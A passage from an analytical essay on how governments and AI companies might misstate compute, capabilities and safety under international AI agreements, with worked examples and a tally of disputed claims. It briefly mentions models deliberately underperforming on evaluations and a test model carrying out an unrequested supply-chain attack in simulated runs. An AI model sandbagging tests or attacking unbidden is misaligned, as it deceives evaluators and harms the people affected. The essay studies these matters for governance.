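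Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously.

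VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. The Chinese news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

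On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. The two governments scheduled the next round of their dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News. They also scheduled another meeting between Trump and Xi for mid-December in Miami, according to Sky News Arabia.

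Britain wants a wider agreement. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes the prime minister's proposal for a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. Developers would have to report incidents, and independent experts would assess their risk management. But such a compact needn't cap anything. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

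### What a state would have to declare

Researchers have gone much further than governments. Most of their proposals start with computing hardware, because only a few companies can make advanced chips and a large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily. One of the strictest is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of Arland's limit, and monitor those above 10^22. States would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility.

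Under a scheme like this, a full declaration would probably list a state's chips, data centres, and training runs above the compute threshold. An agreement might also require the results of tests for dangerous abilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a rule allowing states to deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating the risks to international security.

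Inspectors could check a declared training run with simple arithmetic. Suppose Arland has 30,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and that training uses 40% of this capacity on average. Together they would perform about 10^24 FLOP a day. A run of 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 87 days, and a run of 1.6 × 10^26 would take about 154. If Arland declares the smaller run but electricity records show that the data centre was busy for 154 days, it would have to account for the other 67 days. It could say that the chips spent those days serving customers, or that training used only 22.5% of their capacity.

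To rule out such excuses, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Engineers haven't yet built or thoroughly tested many of these devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) examines how a state could prove that it is following the rules without revealing its secrets.

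If a state did have to make these declarations while its rivals were listening, the two pressures would give the following predictions.

| Claim | To inspectors | To rivals | What could reverse the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and training compute | Too low | Too high, if stated at all | A rule requiring percentage cuts |
| National strength in AI | Too high, but vague | Too high | Fear of sabotage or of new export controls |
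| Dangerous capabilities | Too low | Hints that are too high | A capability that no state wants to admit to |
| Safety and control | Too high | Too high | A wish to frighten a rival or win support for a treaty |

### Chips and training compute

Inspectors can punish a state for having too many chips or training too large a model, so the state has a reason to report too little. The easiest way to do this is to leave something out. Iraq at first declared only what it thought the inspectors already knew, and a state under an AI agreement might likewise declare the data centres that satellites can see and omit the smaller ones. If it got some chips by evading another country's export controls, declaring them could also expose its suppliers.

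A state may be able to exploit a loose definition instead of lying. Suppose Arland trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, stops, and then resumes training it with another 0.8 × 10^26. If the treaty counts these as two runs, both are legal, although the finished model took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Whether Arland's declaration is accurate would then depend on how the treaty defines a run, as with Israel's use of "introduce".

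A rule that requires every state to cut its chips by a fixed percentage would create the opposite incentive. Suppose Arland has 100,000 chips and has to give up 30% of them. If it declares 140,000, it has to give up 42,000, but 40,000 of those never existed. It loses only 2,000 real chips, and its new official total of 98,000 is accurate. Inspectors could prevent this by counting the chips before the cuts begin.

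### National strength

A government can claim to lead the world in AI without stating a measurable quantity or admitting to a violation, so one that wants prestige or deterrence has little reason not to exaggerate. Chan even thinks Trump can approve talks with China more easily because he is confident that America leads.

The incentive is weaker for a state in second place. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, says in VOA's report that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Such a state may want to look strong enough to be worth bargaining with, but not so strong that the leader tightens its export controls. It could overstate its AI capabilities when it wants recognition, or understate them when it wants chips.

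### Dangerous capabilities

A high score on a test of hacking ability might oblige Arland to delay a model's release or add safeguards, which gives it a reason to report low scores to inspectors. Even honest test results tend to be too low, because they show only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and another team with better tools might get more out of it. A developer that wants a low score can put little effort into the testing, and a model can deliberately perform below its ability. An inspector should therefore treat a high score as stronger evidence than a low one.

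But Arland's rival may be more cautious if it thinks the model is dangerous. Arland can't describe the flaws the model has found without losing the use of them, so it is more likely to hint at them. The hint might come from a retired general or a company executive whom the government can disown, as Pakistan disowned Khan.

A state has good reason to hint at its AI's cyber capabilities, which many governments openly maintain, but less reason to hint that its AI could help with biological weapons. Nearly every state has renounced those weapons by treaty, and boasting about them would alarm allies as much as rivals, so states will probably play down this capability to everyone.

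### Safety and control

A rival wants to hear that Arland's AI won't start a war by accident, inspectors want to hear that Arland can restrain the AI, and Arland's citizens want to hear both. None of these audiences gives Arland a reason to understate its control over the AI, so mutual discipline can't keep its claims honest.

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a wrong belief held by the rival or the inspector is worth zero to Arland. If Arland's models are well controlled, it gains 2 when the rival learns this and 3 when the inspector does. If they are poorly controlled, it loses 2 and 3 instead. Telling the truth in public therefore gains Arland 5 in the first case and loses it 5 in the second, so it will say "well controlled" whatever the truth is. Adding a second audience only raises the stakes. Claims about safety may therefore be the least informative claims unless outsiders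 can test the systems.

The understanding between Trump and Xi is a claim of this kind. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. A military that wants this speed can gain by assuring its rivals that people make the decisions while it hands more of them to machines. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation once. If one approval at the start is enough, the military may not even need to lie, because an almost entirely automated attack would still involve a human.

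Incident reports would also make control look better than it is. Each report admits a failure, so a government would probably report too few incidents and describe them too mildly. But if it had attacked on purpose, it would have a reason to claim that it had lost control. Suppose nine in ten AI intrusions from Arland are accidents, and Arland calls all ten accidents. The rival should still think there is a 10% chance that any one of them was deliberate. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't under deliberate attack.

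Some official statements about safety are much less reassuring. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But the institute was describing the technology in general, while the prediction applies to what a state says about its own systems. The British government was also asking other countries for an agreement, so admitting the danger helped its case. Even when describing its own systems, though, a state might want a rival to fear that its AI would retaliate automatically.

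### A model trained with 1.6 times the permitted compute

One of these claims can reveal that another is false. Suppose Arland trains a model with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP under a treaty that allows only 1 × 10^26. Its treaty office declares 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, 44% below the true figure. Its defence ministry then announces, truthfully, that the model can break into 70 of 100 test networks.

Suppose that other countries' models show what ordinary training methods can achieve. A run of 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP typically produces a model that can break into 58 networks, and a run of 1.6 × 10^26 produces one that can break into 70. The state's announcement is then evidence of the hidden compute. An inspector who at first saw a 20% chance of a violation might think that a model from the larger run would have a 90% chance of doing this well, and one from a legal run only a 15% chance. The announcement would then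 raise the inspector's estimate of a violation to 60%.

Arland can answer that it has better algorithms. It needs to claim only that they get 1.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.8, times as much out of each operation as ordinary ones do. That is plausible, since Arland would have to be only six or seven months ahead if researchers' improvements halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. An inspector who thinks Arland's researchers are good enough to do this half the time would put the chance of a violation at 31% instead of 60%.

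The explanation could also be true, since a compliant Arland with excellent researchers would make the same declaration, boast and claim about efficiency. It could support the claim by training two small models in front of inspectors, one with ordinary methods and one with its own. But the demonstration might reveal the methods to rivals, and an advantage in small models may not carry over to large ones.

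A strong result could have other innocent explanations. Arland may have let the model work much longer on each network during the test, which takes computing power but not training compute. Or it may have trained the model on the answers of a more powerful one, and so benefited from compute that someone else had already used. A strong result is therefore evidence, but not proof, of a large training run.

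A false claim about efficiency becomes harder to maintain over time. If inspectors watch Arland's next run closely and confirm that it used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, they will expect that model to break into about 70 networks too. If it breaks into only 58, Arland will have to explain why its algorithms seem less efficient than it claimed. It could avoid this by breaking the limit again or by not publishing the result, but both would be risky.

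Claiming high efficiency has a drawback for Arland even when the claim is true. If each operation in Arland is worth 1.8 ordinary ones, a legal run of 1 × 10^26 FLOP gives it the kind of model the limit was supposed to prevent, so its treaty partners will want to lower the limit. Arland may therefore hide a real efficiency gain when the parties are about to review the limit. It may also invent a gain when it has to explain a suspiciously good model.

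A compliant state that exaggerates its results also risks looking guilty of a violation it didn't commit. Arland would look guilty if it used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and claimed its model could break into 70 networks when it can break into only 58. Outside an agreement, the same boast would do it little harm. A compute limit should therefore make governments more careful about precise boasts and more inclined to make vague ones, such as a claim to have the best model in the world.

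### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Inspectors can count warheads, but an AI model's capability depends partly on who is using it and how. The same model might break into 40 test networks by itself and 70 with good tools and more time. Arland could give the first figure to inspectors and the second to its rival, and both would be accurate. A claim about capability therefore means little without a description of the test.

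Models are also files, and anyone who can read a file can copy it. Iraq couldn't prove that it had destroyed its missiles, although missiles are large and leave debris. A state would find it even harder to prove that it had deleted a forbidden model, since a copy might fit on a few drives. A state that truthfully says it has no dangerous model may also have a stolen one the next day. Running a large model for many users still takes a lot of chips, which is another reason the verification proposals concentrate on hardware.

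Governments made most of the important claims in the nuclear cases, but private companies make most of the claims about AI. Companies want customers and investors, so they may boast about a model without asking what their government has declared, and a chief executive could unintentionally expose a false declaration. Companies can also cause a government to declare too little by not telling it about a training run or an accident. As in Iraq, a false declaration therefore doesn't always mean that the leaders lied.

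Selling a model also reveals much of what it can do. No state sold its nuclear weapons to the public, but AI companies have to let customers use their models to make money from them, and rivals can become customers. Understating a commercial model's general ability would be difficult and would lose sales. Companies can still keep their best models for internal use or restrict them to selected customers, so the publicly available models may be much weaker than the state's best system.

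Some developers go further and publish the model itself, so that anyone can download and test it. A government can't easily exaggerate or play down such a model's abilities for long, although later users may train it further and discover abilities that its developer missed. Testing an open model doesn't show how much compute went into it. An inspector could have learned from such tests that Arland's model could break into 70 networks, but not whether Arland had used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP or 1.6 × 10^26.

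These differences suggest that official claims about released models will be more accurate than the nuclear record would predict, while claims about unreleased models and training runs may be less accurate. It may also be harder to tell when a claim was false, because an AI developer might take only months to develop a capability it had already claimed to have, whereas North Korea took years.

### The threat of sabotage

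A state has reason to look weak to avoid sabotage as well as to satisfy inspectors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and they call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The rivals would be trying to prevent both domination by one state and a disaster caused by an AI that nobody could control.

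If they are right, a state would have most reason to hide work on AI that improves itself, since such work looks most like a bid for dominance. It could still advertise its medical research and commercial chatbots. Even if the treaty allowed all its large data centres, the state would want to declare as few as possible, because a saboteur could use the list to choose targets.

Critics' doubts about such attacks matter here because a state has no reason to hide from an attack that wouldn't work. Suppose stopping a threatening project would spare a rival a loss of 100, and attacking would mean a loss of 20. If an attack would succeed half the time, it is worthwhile if the rival thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the project is threatening, so Arland has a strong reason to keep that estimate below 40%. But if an attack would succeed only one time in ten, it is never worthwhile, even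 if the rival is certain that the project is threatening.

A defender of the sabotage argument could reply that an attack can be useful without destroying a project, since a six-month delay might be enough if the rival is only six months behind. The rival could also lose much less than 20 by launching a cyberattack, especially if nobody could prove who did it. If the loss is 5, an attack that works one time in ten becomes worthwhile when the rival thinks the project is more than 50% likely to be a threat.

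Arland could respond by exaggerating what it has instead of hiding it. If it convinces the rival that it has copies of its model in many secret places and spare chips to run them on, an attack looks less useful. The claim about copies is plausible because models are easy to copy. The claim about spare chips is riskier, since an inspector may ask why Arland didn't declare them.

The most powerful governments don't yet talk as though they fear sabotage. Trump has said that the United States is "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", according to VOA. This is some evidence against the idea that the threat of sabotage already restrains the leading powers, but a president may feel protected by nuclear weapons, and public boasts are a poor guide to secret projects.

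Successful sabotage could also leave a state looking stronger than it is. Suppose a covert attack ruins Arland's most important training run. If Arland admitted the failure, the attacker would learn that its method works, and other rivals would learn that Arland is vulnerable. So Arland would probably say nothing, or announce that the project was on schedule.

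## Which way have official AI claims erred so far?

Official AI claims have erred in both directions, but plain errors are less common than you might think from the arguments about them. Often two speakers gave different figures because they counted different things, or a company left out something inconvenient.

Nobody made any of these claims under an arms agreement, so they are evidence only by analogy. The reasons to look weak came from export controls, which the United States uses to keep advanced chips from China, and from safety rules that developers mostly write for themselves. The reasons to look strong were rivalry, customers and prestige. A company that plays down its progress to protect its chip supply differs somewhat from a state hiding a training run, because no inspector has a right to enter the company's data centres. Some of the most important claims concern a rival's strength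 instead of the speaker's own, and the two-audience theory makes no prediction about those.

### Two American counts of Huawei's chips

The Chinese electronics company Huawei designs the Ascend, China's main alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

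Kessler's figure was almost certainly too low. A week before the hearing, TrendForce (2025) had cited a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put the year's output at 805,000 and called the lower number "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, later estimated 800,000. The lowest outside figure, a reported target of 400,000 that Epoch AI had cited earlier, is still twice what Kessler told Congress.

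Part of the gap may come from definitions. Kessler applied the figure of 200,000 to Ascends, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had used it for all the advanced chips China could produce, including those for smartphones. The gap may also depend on what counts as Chinese production. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. The better Ascend, the 910C, needs two dies and the older 910B needs one, so Huawei's entire 2025 output needed about 1.5 million dies, all of which could have come from that stockpile.

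Memory was even scarcer, and Patel and colleagues expected Chinese factories to make only enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. So 200,000 might have been a fair estimate of how many Ascends China could build in 2025 entirely from its own parts. But a legislator who wanted to know how much computing power China was about to gain needed an estimate that also counted chips made with foreign parts.

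Six months later American officials were describing a much stronger Huawei. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. He had concluded that the risk was lower because Huawei already offered comparable systems, according to an unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). Tom's Hardware adds that officials reportedly thought Huawei could produce "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds, including 430,000 910Cs. If "a few million" means at least two million, the officials' figure for the 910C alone was at least half a million higher than Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascends.

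Here, too, the officials may have been counting something else, in this case silicon without the memory that finished chips need. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory, so someone who looked only at the silicon might well say "capable". The outside estimates have flaws too. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 without memory smuggling. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei put what was probably memory of that kind into half of the chips in Epoch's estimate.

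The officials also compared complete systems and found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, according to Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025). In a 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on China, chairman John Moolenaar accepted that Huawei's system was faster but noted that it used more than five times as many chips. He thought total computing power mattered more. On that measure, Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

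Each American estimate suited the policy at the time. In June the Commerce Department was defending its export controls, and Lutnick took the low figure as evidence that they worked. In December the White House was loosening them, and a strong Huawei made the sale look less risky. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said taking market share from Huawei had been "part of our calculation", according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

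The estimates matched the policy, but that doesn't prove anyone slanted the numbers. Officials may have learned more, and the December assessment reached the public through a leak, so nobody had to defend it. Moolenaar was promoting his own policy of keeping the controls. But the speaker and the rival were the same in both months, so neither can explain why the error changed direction.

### How far China is behind

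Outside tests support Trump's claim that America leads the world in AI, though the claim contains no number. American intelligence agencies were nearly as vague in March 2026, when they called China "the most capable competitor in this field", according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

In April 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found the model about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were about two months old.

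CAISI tested the models on nine sets of problems and scored them with a method borrowed from school exams that places each model's ability and each problem's difficulty on a single scale. A lead of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a problem. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, from the American developer OpenAI, scored 1,260. On a problem that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

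| Test | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Programming, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have invented its scores, since CAISI reproduced its result on GPQA-Diamond. But DeepSeek chose which tests to publish, and its selection didn't include the two in the bottom rows. A reader who saw only DeepSeek's charts would have thought V4 about six months more advanced than CAISI did, even if every score in them was right.

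DeepSeek was more modest in words. Tom's Hardware reports that it admitted V4 was roughly three to six months behind the leading American models. If the true lag was seven or eight months, DeepSeek still understated it by about one to five months.

CAISI is also an interested party. It belongs to the department that runs the export controls, which look more effective if Chinese models are falling behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and points to Artificial Analysis's independent index, which shows the gap staying about the same while CAISI's chart shows it widening. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench because CAISI hasn't released it.

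But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favor, that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Epoch AI, which isn't part of any government, puts the lag at about seven months, according to The Cipher Brief. CAISI's figure of eight months therefore looks about right, but its claim that the gap is widening is less well supported.

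In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, so this is close to an official claim. The figure is compatible with CAISI's results, in which V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 3 points in competition mathematics and by 34 on PortBench. When the best models get almost everything right on a test, the gap between them has to be small, even if one is much better at harder work.

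Anthropic gave another account of the trend in July 2026, when it was asking for tighter export controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic said Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A supporter of export controls can cite a widening gap as evidence that the controls are working, or a closing gap as evidence that they need to be stricter.

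Anthropic's July statement should also be checked against figures from July rather than November, because the standing of Chinese models changed in between. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

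All these comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. A security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief says the real gap could therefore be smaller or larger than the public one.

### Huawei's weak chips and powerful machines

In June 2025, two days before Kessler's testimony, People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, published an interview with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei. Ren said that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its individual chips were still one generation behind American ones. A note in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider 2025), a translation of the interview, says that Huawei and the Chinese government had every incentive to play down what Huawei could do. If Huawei looked weak, Washington might think it could safely relax its controls on chipmaking supplies.

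Ren's modest-sounding claim that Huawei's chips were "one generation behind" may not have been an understatement. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and is two generations old. "One generation" would be too generous to the 950, but Ren was talking about earlier chips, and Huawei made the 950's dies much smaller than the 910C's, so the comparison doesn't settle whether he was right in 2025. Semafor's *Huawei chips 'one generation behind' US, CEO says* (2025) says his remarks largely confirmed a press report that the chips often overheated.

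Later in the same People's Daily interview, Ren said there was no need to worry about chips, because Huawei could link enough of them together to match the best results anywhere. He had also been upbeat that February in a meeting with Xi Jinping, which CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites as an example of renewed optimism about Chinese chips. Ren sounded both strong and weak in the interview, and he had reasons for both, since Xi can send Huawei money and customers and Washington can cut off its suppliers.

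Huawei boasted more openly to customers. At a company conference in September 2025, Huawei executive Eric Xu announced in his speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu 2025), that the company's planned Atlas 950 system would be the world's most powerful machine of its kind for years. He said it would have 56.8 times as many chips as a system Nvidia was planning and 6.7 times the computing power.

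Dividing the second number by the first gives about 0.12, so Xu's boast implies that each Huawei chip would have roughly an eighth of the power of the Nvidia chip. In the same speech, he said that China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time. Huawei's machine can still be the most powerful even if its chips are behind. Neither of the systems he compared was on the market yet, so outsiders couldn't test them to check his figures.

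Huawei was less open about where its chips came from. TechInsights, a research firm, took several 910Cs apart and found dies from TSMC and parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Moolenaar complained that Huawei had been unwilling to acknowledge this. Huawei could have kept quiet to hide forbidden supplies, as one would expect under a limit on chips, or to make Chinese industry look more advanced than it was.

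### What DeepSeek left out

When DeepSeek released an earlier model, V3, in December 2024, its technical report put the cost of training at $5.576 million. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The run would have taken about 57 days on the 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips DeepSeek said it used.

DeepSeek's cost figure left out earlier research and experiments, as the company itself said. Many commentators still repeated it as the cost of building a leading AI model from scratch. The figure may be accurate for the final training run, but it is far too low for the whole project. A treaty declaration that covered only final training runs would also understate the work involved, even if every number in it were correct.

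Some outside evidence supports the claimed type of chip. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Moolenaar cited records showing that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s. This evidence concerns a later model, R1, and does not show how many chips DeepSeek had.

The dispute over V4 is more serious. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, possibly in breach of American export controls, and would remove technical traces of their use. The official wouldn't say how the government knew, according to the Deccan Herald's version of the story. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* adds that the official expected DeepSeek to credit Huawei's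 chips in public.

When V4 came out that April, Tom's Hardware wrote that DeepSeek had trained it on Ascends. Quartz (2026) more cautiously reported that Huawei said its processors had been used in the training, but that nobody knew for how much of it. DeepSeek could have used both kinds of chip, in which case Huawei and the American official would both be right.

This case is the closest of these to a false declaration of compute, and it has no score. If DeepSeek used banned chips, it had a strong reason not to report them. But an anonymous official who favours stricter enforcement can make such an accusation at almost no risk.

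### One model, two scores

Companies and outside testers can disagree without either being wrong. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. It ran the model in two harnesses, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers as it works. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's method of managing the model's memory.

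OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true of the second score but overstates the first by 37 points. The foundation considers the standard harness the fair way to compare companies, since every model gets the same help. OpenAI can reply that its customers will use its tools, so the higher score is closer to what they will get. Arland could exploit a gap like this by giving its rival the higher score and its inspectors the lower one.

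### When a developer says its model is dangerous

Some developers set danger thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached its "High" level for hacking, as a precaution. In August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level.

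Some of these statements are easier to check than others. "We can't rule it out" describes OpenAI's evidence, so it would remain true even if the model later proved harmless. The September announcement is firmer, and outsiders have partly checked it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model completed an unrequested attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests a real increase in danger, but it doesn't show that Astra meets OpenAI's definition of "Critical", because a model can score higher on such a test by being more willing to attack, not only by being better at it.

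Sceptics call announcements like OpenAI's hype. A company that says its model is too dangerous for general use is also claiming that the model is very good, and the warning may help it win rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. But OpenAI kept Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. These restrictions presumably lose it some sales, which makes the warning more believable than a press release alone. They aren't conclusive evidence, because scarcity can also attract customers.

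Developers also face the opposite charge, that they play down danger. A company that sets the threshold, runs the tests and sells the model has an obvious reason to find that the model falls just short. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The two findings are compatible, because the threshold could require more than significant help. But to check the second finding, an outsider would need access to the model without its safeguards and would have to run very dangerous experiments.

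Both charges could be right if companies, like states, have reason to advertise their AI's hacking ability and play down its ability in biology. But one announcement of each kind, from two different companies, is far too little evidence that they do.

### The tally

| Claim | Audience | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025: Huawei can make 200,000 Ascends | Congress | About 800,000 | Error, too low |
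| US officials, December 2025: a few million 910Cs possible in 2026 | Press, by leak | About 430,000 | Error, too high |
| US officials, December 2025: Huawei's system equals Nvidia's | Press, by leak | Yes, with five times the chips | Definition |
| CAISI, May 2026: V4 is eight months behind | Public | Epoch AI: about seven | Close to zero |
| China Daily, October 2026: the gap is 3 percent | Foreign readers | Depends on the test | Definition |
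| Ren, June 2025: one generation behind | Chinese public, Washington | None for the right chip | Unknown |
| Huawei, September 2025: most powerful system | Customers | More chips, each weaker | Definition |
| Huawei, 2025: silent on the 910C's foreign parts | Customers, Washington | Found in a teardown | Omission |
| DeepSeek, December 2024: V3 cost $5.6 million to train | Developers | Leaves out research | Omission, too low |
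| DeepSeek, April 2026: V4 matches recent leaders on chosen tests | Developers | Worse on tests not chosen | Omission, too high |
| DeepSeek, April 2026: V4 is three to six months behind | Developers | Seven or eight | Error, too high |
| Huawei, April 2026: its chips helped train V4 | Customers | Share not known | Unknown |
| Anthropic, July 2026: Chinese rivals are closing the gap | US officials | Measured trends conflict | Unknown |
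| OpenAI, September 2026: Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3 | Customers | 99.9% or 62.7% | Definition |
| OpenAI, August 2026: can't rule out "Critical" | Public, governments | Can't be scored | Unknown |
| Anthropic, June 2026: weapons threshold not crossed | Public, governments | None | Unknown |

The table lists three errors, three omissions, four differences of definition, five unknowns and one claim that was about right. Two of the three errors are American statements about Huawei, and they err in opposite directions.

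The theory has to explain the four remaining errors and omissions, in which companies described themselves. It predicts that claims will overstate strength and understate hardware and compute. DeepSeek's two claims about V4 and its cost figure for V3 fit this prediction. Huawei's silence about foreign parts fits if the company was hiding forbidden supplies, but not if it wanted to make Chinese industry look good.

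This is weak support, because three of the four cases come from one company, two of those concern the same model, and DeepSeek openly stated what its cost figure left out. No inspector was going to check any of these claims, either. The prediction that states will exaggerate how well they control their AI is untested, because the table contains no claim of that kind that outsiders could check.

Much of the fit could come from how the examples were chosen. As in the nuclear cases, these claims are well known because somebody disputed them, and exaggeration is easier to detect than concealment. Outsiders can rerun a test on a published model within days, but a company that hides its chips well appears in the table as "unknown" or not at all.

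It is also too easy to find a motive afterwards. Ren's modesty fits the theory because he feared export controls, but boasting would have fitted too, because Huawei wanted customers. Researchers could test the theory more strictly by choosing the speakers and the period in advance, including every measurable claim, and recording the expected direction of error before checking whether the claims were accurate.

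## How should such claims be read, and can an agreement make them more accurate?

An inspector learns very little when Arland says it is within the limit, but can be nearly certain of a breach if Arland admits one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why.

Suppose the inspector initially sees a 50% chance that Arland has broken the compute limit. A violator says "compliant" 80% of the time and otherwise admits the breach, while a state that has kept to the limit always says "compliant". In 100 such cases, the inspector would hear "compliant" from 40 violators and 50 honest states. The chance of a breach after hearing it is therefore 40 out of 90, or 44%, only six points lower than before. The other ten cases are admissions, all from violators, so if Arland admits a breach, the inspector can be certain it broke the limit.

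### Who loses if people believe it?

A statement is strong evidence if the speaker would make it much more often when it is true than when it is false. Speakers usually lie because they expect to gain from being believed, so a claim that would hurt the speaker if believed is probably true. Outsiders should therefore give the most weight to claims that go against the speaker's interest with the audience it cares about. A state that wants people to believe a more convenient claim can back it with an action that would hurt a violator more than a compliant state, such as giving up chips that a violator would need.

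This rule fails when the outsider is wrong about which audience a claim is meant for. Suppose a weak, compliant Arland sometimes confesses to a breach it never committed, because it would rather accept the inspector's penalty than let its rival see how weak it is. The table compares an Arland that never does this with one that does it 15% of the time.

| What Arland says | How often, if in breach | How often, if compliant | Chance of a breach afterwards |
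|---|---|---|---|
| "Compliant", no false confessions | 80% | 100% | 44% |
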